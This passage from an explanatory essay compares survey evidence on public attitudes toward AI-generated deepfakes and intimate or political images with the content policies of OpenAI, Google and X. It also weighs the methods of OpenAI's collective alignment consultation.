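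Realism is harder to assess, because YouGov asked only about "realistic" pictures of public figures and not about cartoons. The ten-country survey did compare deepfakes with real images, and people treated the deepfakes as less serious. Secretly filming or photographing someone in an intimate situation scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake, while sharing real images without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake, so the difference seems to shrink once other people can see the image.

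In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), the women's main fear was how quickly a deepfake could spread and pass as credible evidence. They also described a culture in which people blame and morally judge a woman over such content even when they know it is fake. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires consent for likenesses that "could confuse authenticity", addresses the fear about evidence. But neither such a rule nor a label saying that AI made the picture addresses the blame.

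Among the factors researchers varied, sharing and sexual content affect people's judgements a good deal, while fame affects them very little. Consent is probably more basic than sharing or sexual content, since both matter most when consent is absent, but none of these studies varied consent alone.

### Where the written rules differ from opinion

Companies such as OpenAI and Google judge intimate images by whether there was consent, which is also the standard people give in surveys. Unlike the public, these companies don't treat private use more leniently. OpenAI, for example, bans intimate content made without consent whether or not the user shares it. The stricter rule is sensible for an image generator because the company has to decide before the image exists and can't take it back if the user later posts it.

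X's response in January only partly matched public opinion. Besides the worldwide block on edits, X said it would remove all posts showing nudity without the subject's consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But Grok could still generate pictures of a named actress in a bikini where the law allowed it. YouGov asked about generating such pictures, and most Americans opposed it.

The companies are more permissive than the public about pictures of public figures. Google objects to a realistic picture of a president only if it deceives or insults, while most people in both polls would ban such pictures altogether. However, the question was very broad, covering flattering portraits as well as fake arrests, and did not mention satire. Someone who answered "should not be allowed" with fake news in mind might not object to an obvious caricature. Opinion was also less settled here.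 17 per cent of Americans said they didn't know, and 27 per cent of men but only 10 per cent of women favoured allowing the pictures.

Eighty-four per cent of Americans would stop AI tools from generating hate speech, but SpaceXSI's usage policy has no clause on it. YouGov's published list has no question on invented nudes, gore or Nazi flags in historical scenes, where the companies' rules differ most. Respondents were nearly unanimous only about pictures that every company already forbids, at least in its written rules.

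### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) went further than a poll by asking people to judge examples. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each read 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

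The significance of the 80 per cent agreement depends on how OpenAI calculated it. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, guessing would have produced 50 per cent. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training more than the Spec. Participants ranked responses to prompts, which is quite different from deciding what an image generator may do with a stranger's photo.

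OpenAI didn't adopt everything people wanted. LLMBase reports that OpenAI deferred the change on erotica and declined one on tailored political content. OpenAI explained that participants judged each example in isolation, without weighing risks such as mass manipulation or, for erotica, children's safety. That is a fair criticism of the method, but OpenAI still kept to its own view on two of the subjects where the public disagreed with it.

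### From disapproval to refusal

People can find an image contemptible without wanting software to refuse it or the police to investigate it. Tech Policy Press' *Poll: Vast majority of US voters agree* reports that 61 per cent of registered voters surveyed strongly agreed that platforms should be legally accountable if they fail to remove sexual fakes after being notified, and another quarter somewhat agreed. Only 56 per cent wanted criminal penalties for people who create or share such images, while 15 per cent opposed them and nearly a third weren't sure.

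YouGov's phrase "should not be allowed" obscures this disagreement because it could mean a law, a company rule or a filter. The question also doesn't mention that a filter strict enough to stop nearly all bikini edits of real people would block some holiday photos and swimwear advertisements. We don't know how many of the 80 per cent would accept that.

The samples are limited too. Most of the evidence comes from the US, the UK and Australia, usually from people who signed up to answer surveys online. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes another study with 7,231 respondents in those three countries, presumably the same people Henry and colleagues surveyed, so it adds little independent evidence about opinion. Many respondents also knew little about what they were judging. In the ten-country survey, only 28 per cent knew even a little about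 deepfake pornography beforehand.

Some object that a majority's distaste is a poor reason to stop someone from making a picture, and better surveys would not answer that objection. Mill's worry about the tyranny of the majority applies most strongly to art and satire that would poll badly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, about what happens to oneself, and external preferences, about what other people should have. He thought counting external preferences gives some people a say over others' lives that they shouldn't have.

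The distinction is helpful for sorting these surveys. Brigham and colleagues asked people about pictures of themselves, so their answers are evidence of what the person depicted would mind. YouGov asked what tools should be allowed to do for anyone, which invites external preferences, though a woman who wants undressing edits stopped may well be thinking of her own photos. A company that wants to prevent harm to the people depicted should therefore give more weight to answers like those Brigham and colleagues collected. It has less reason to care that most people would rather not see realistic pictures of presidents. (A company that wants to please its customers can count whatever preferences it likes, but it should then ask its customers, who may be more permissive than the general public.)

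Even opinions about harm can be a bad guide to who needs protection. In Eaton and colleagues' experiment, American participants rated the harm of creating a fake nude at 4.11 when the woman was white, 4.05 when she was East Asian and 3.78 when she was Black. A company that based its safeguards on these ratings would protect the Black woman least. The women's faces differed, but their bodies were identical apart from skin tone, and the story about how the picture was made was the same.
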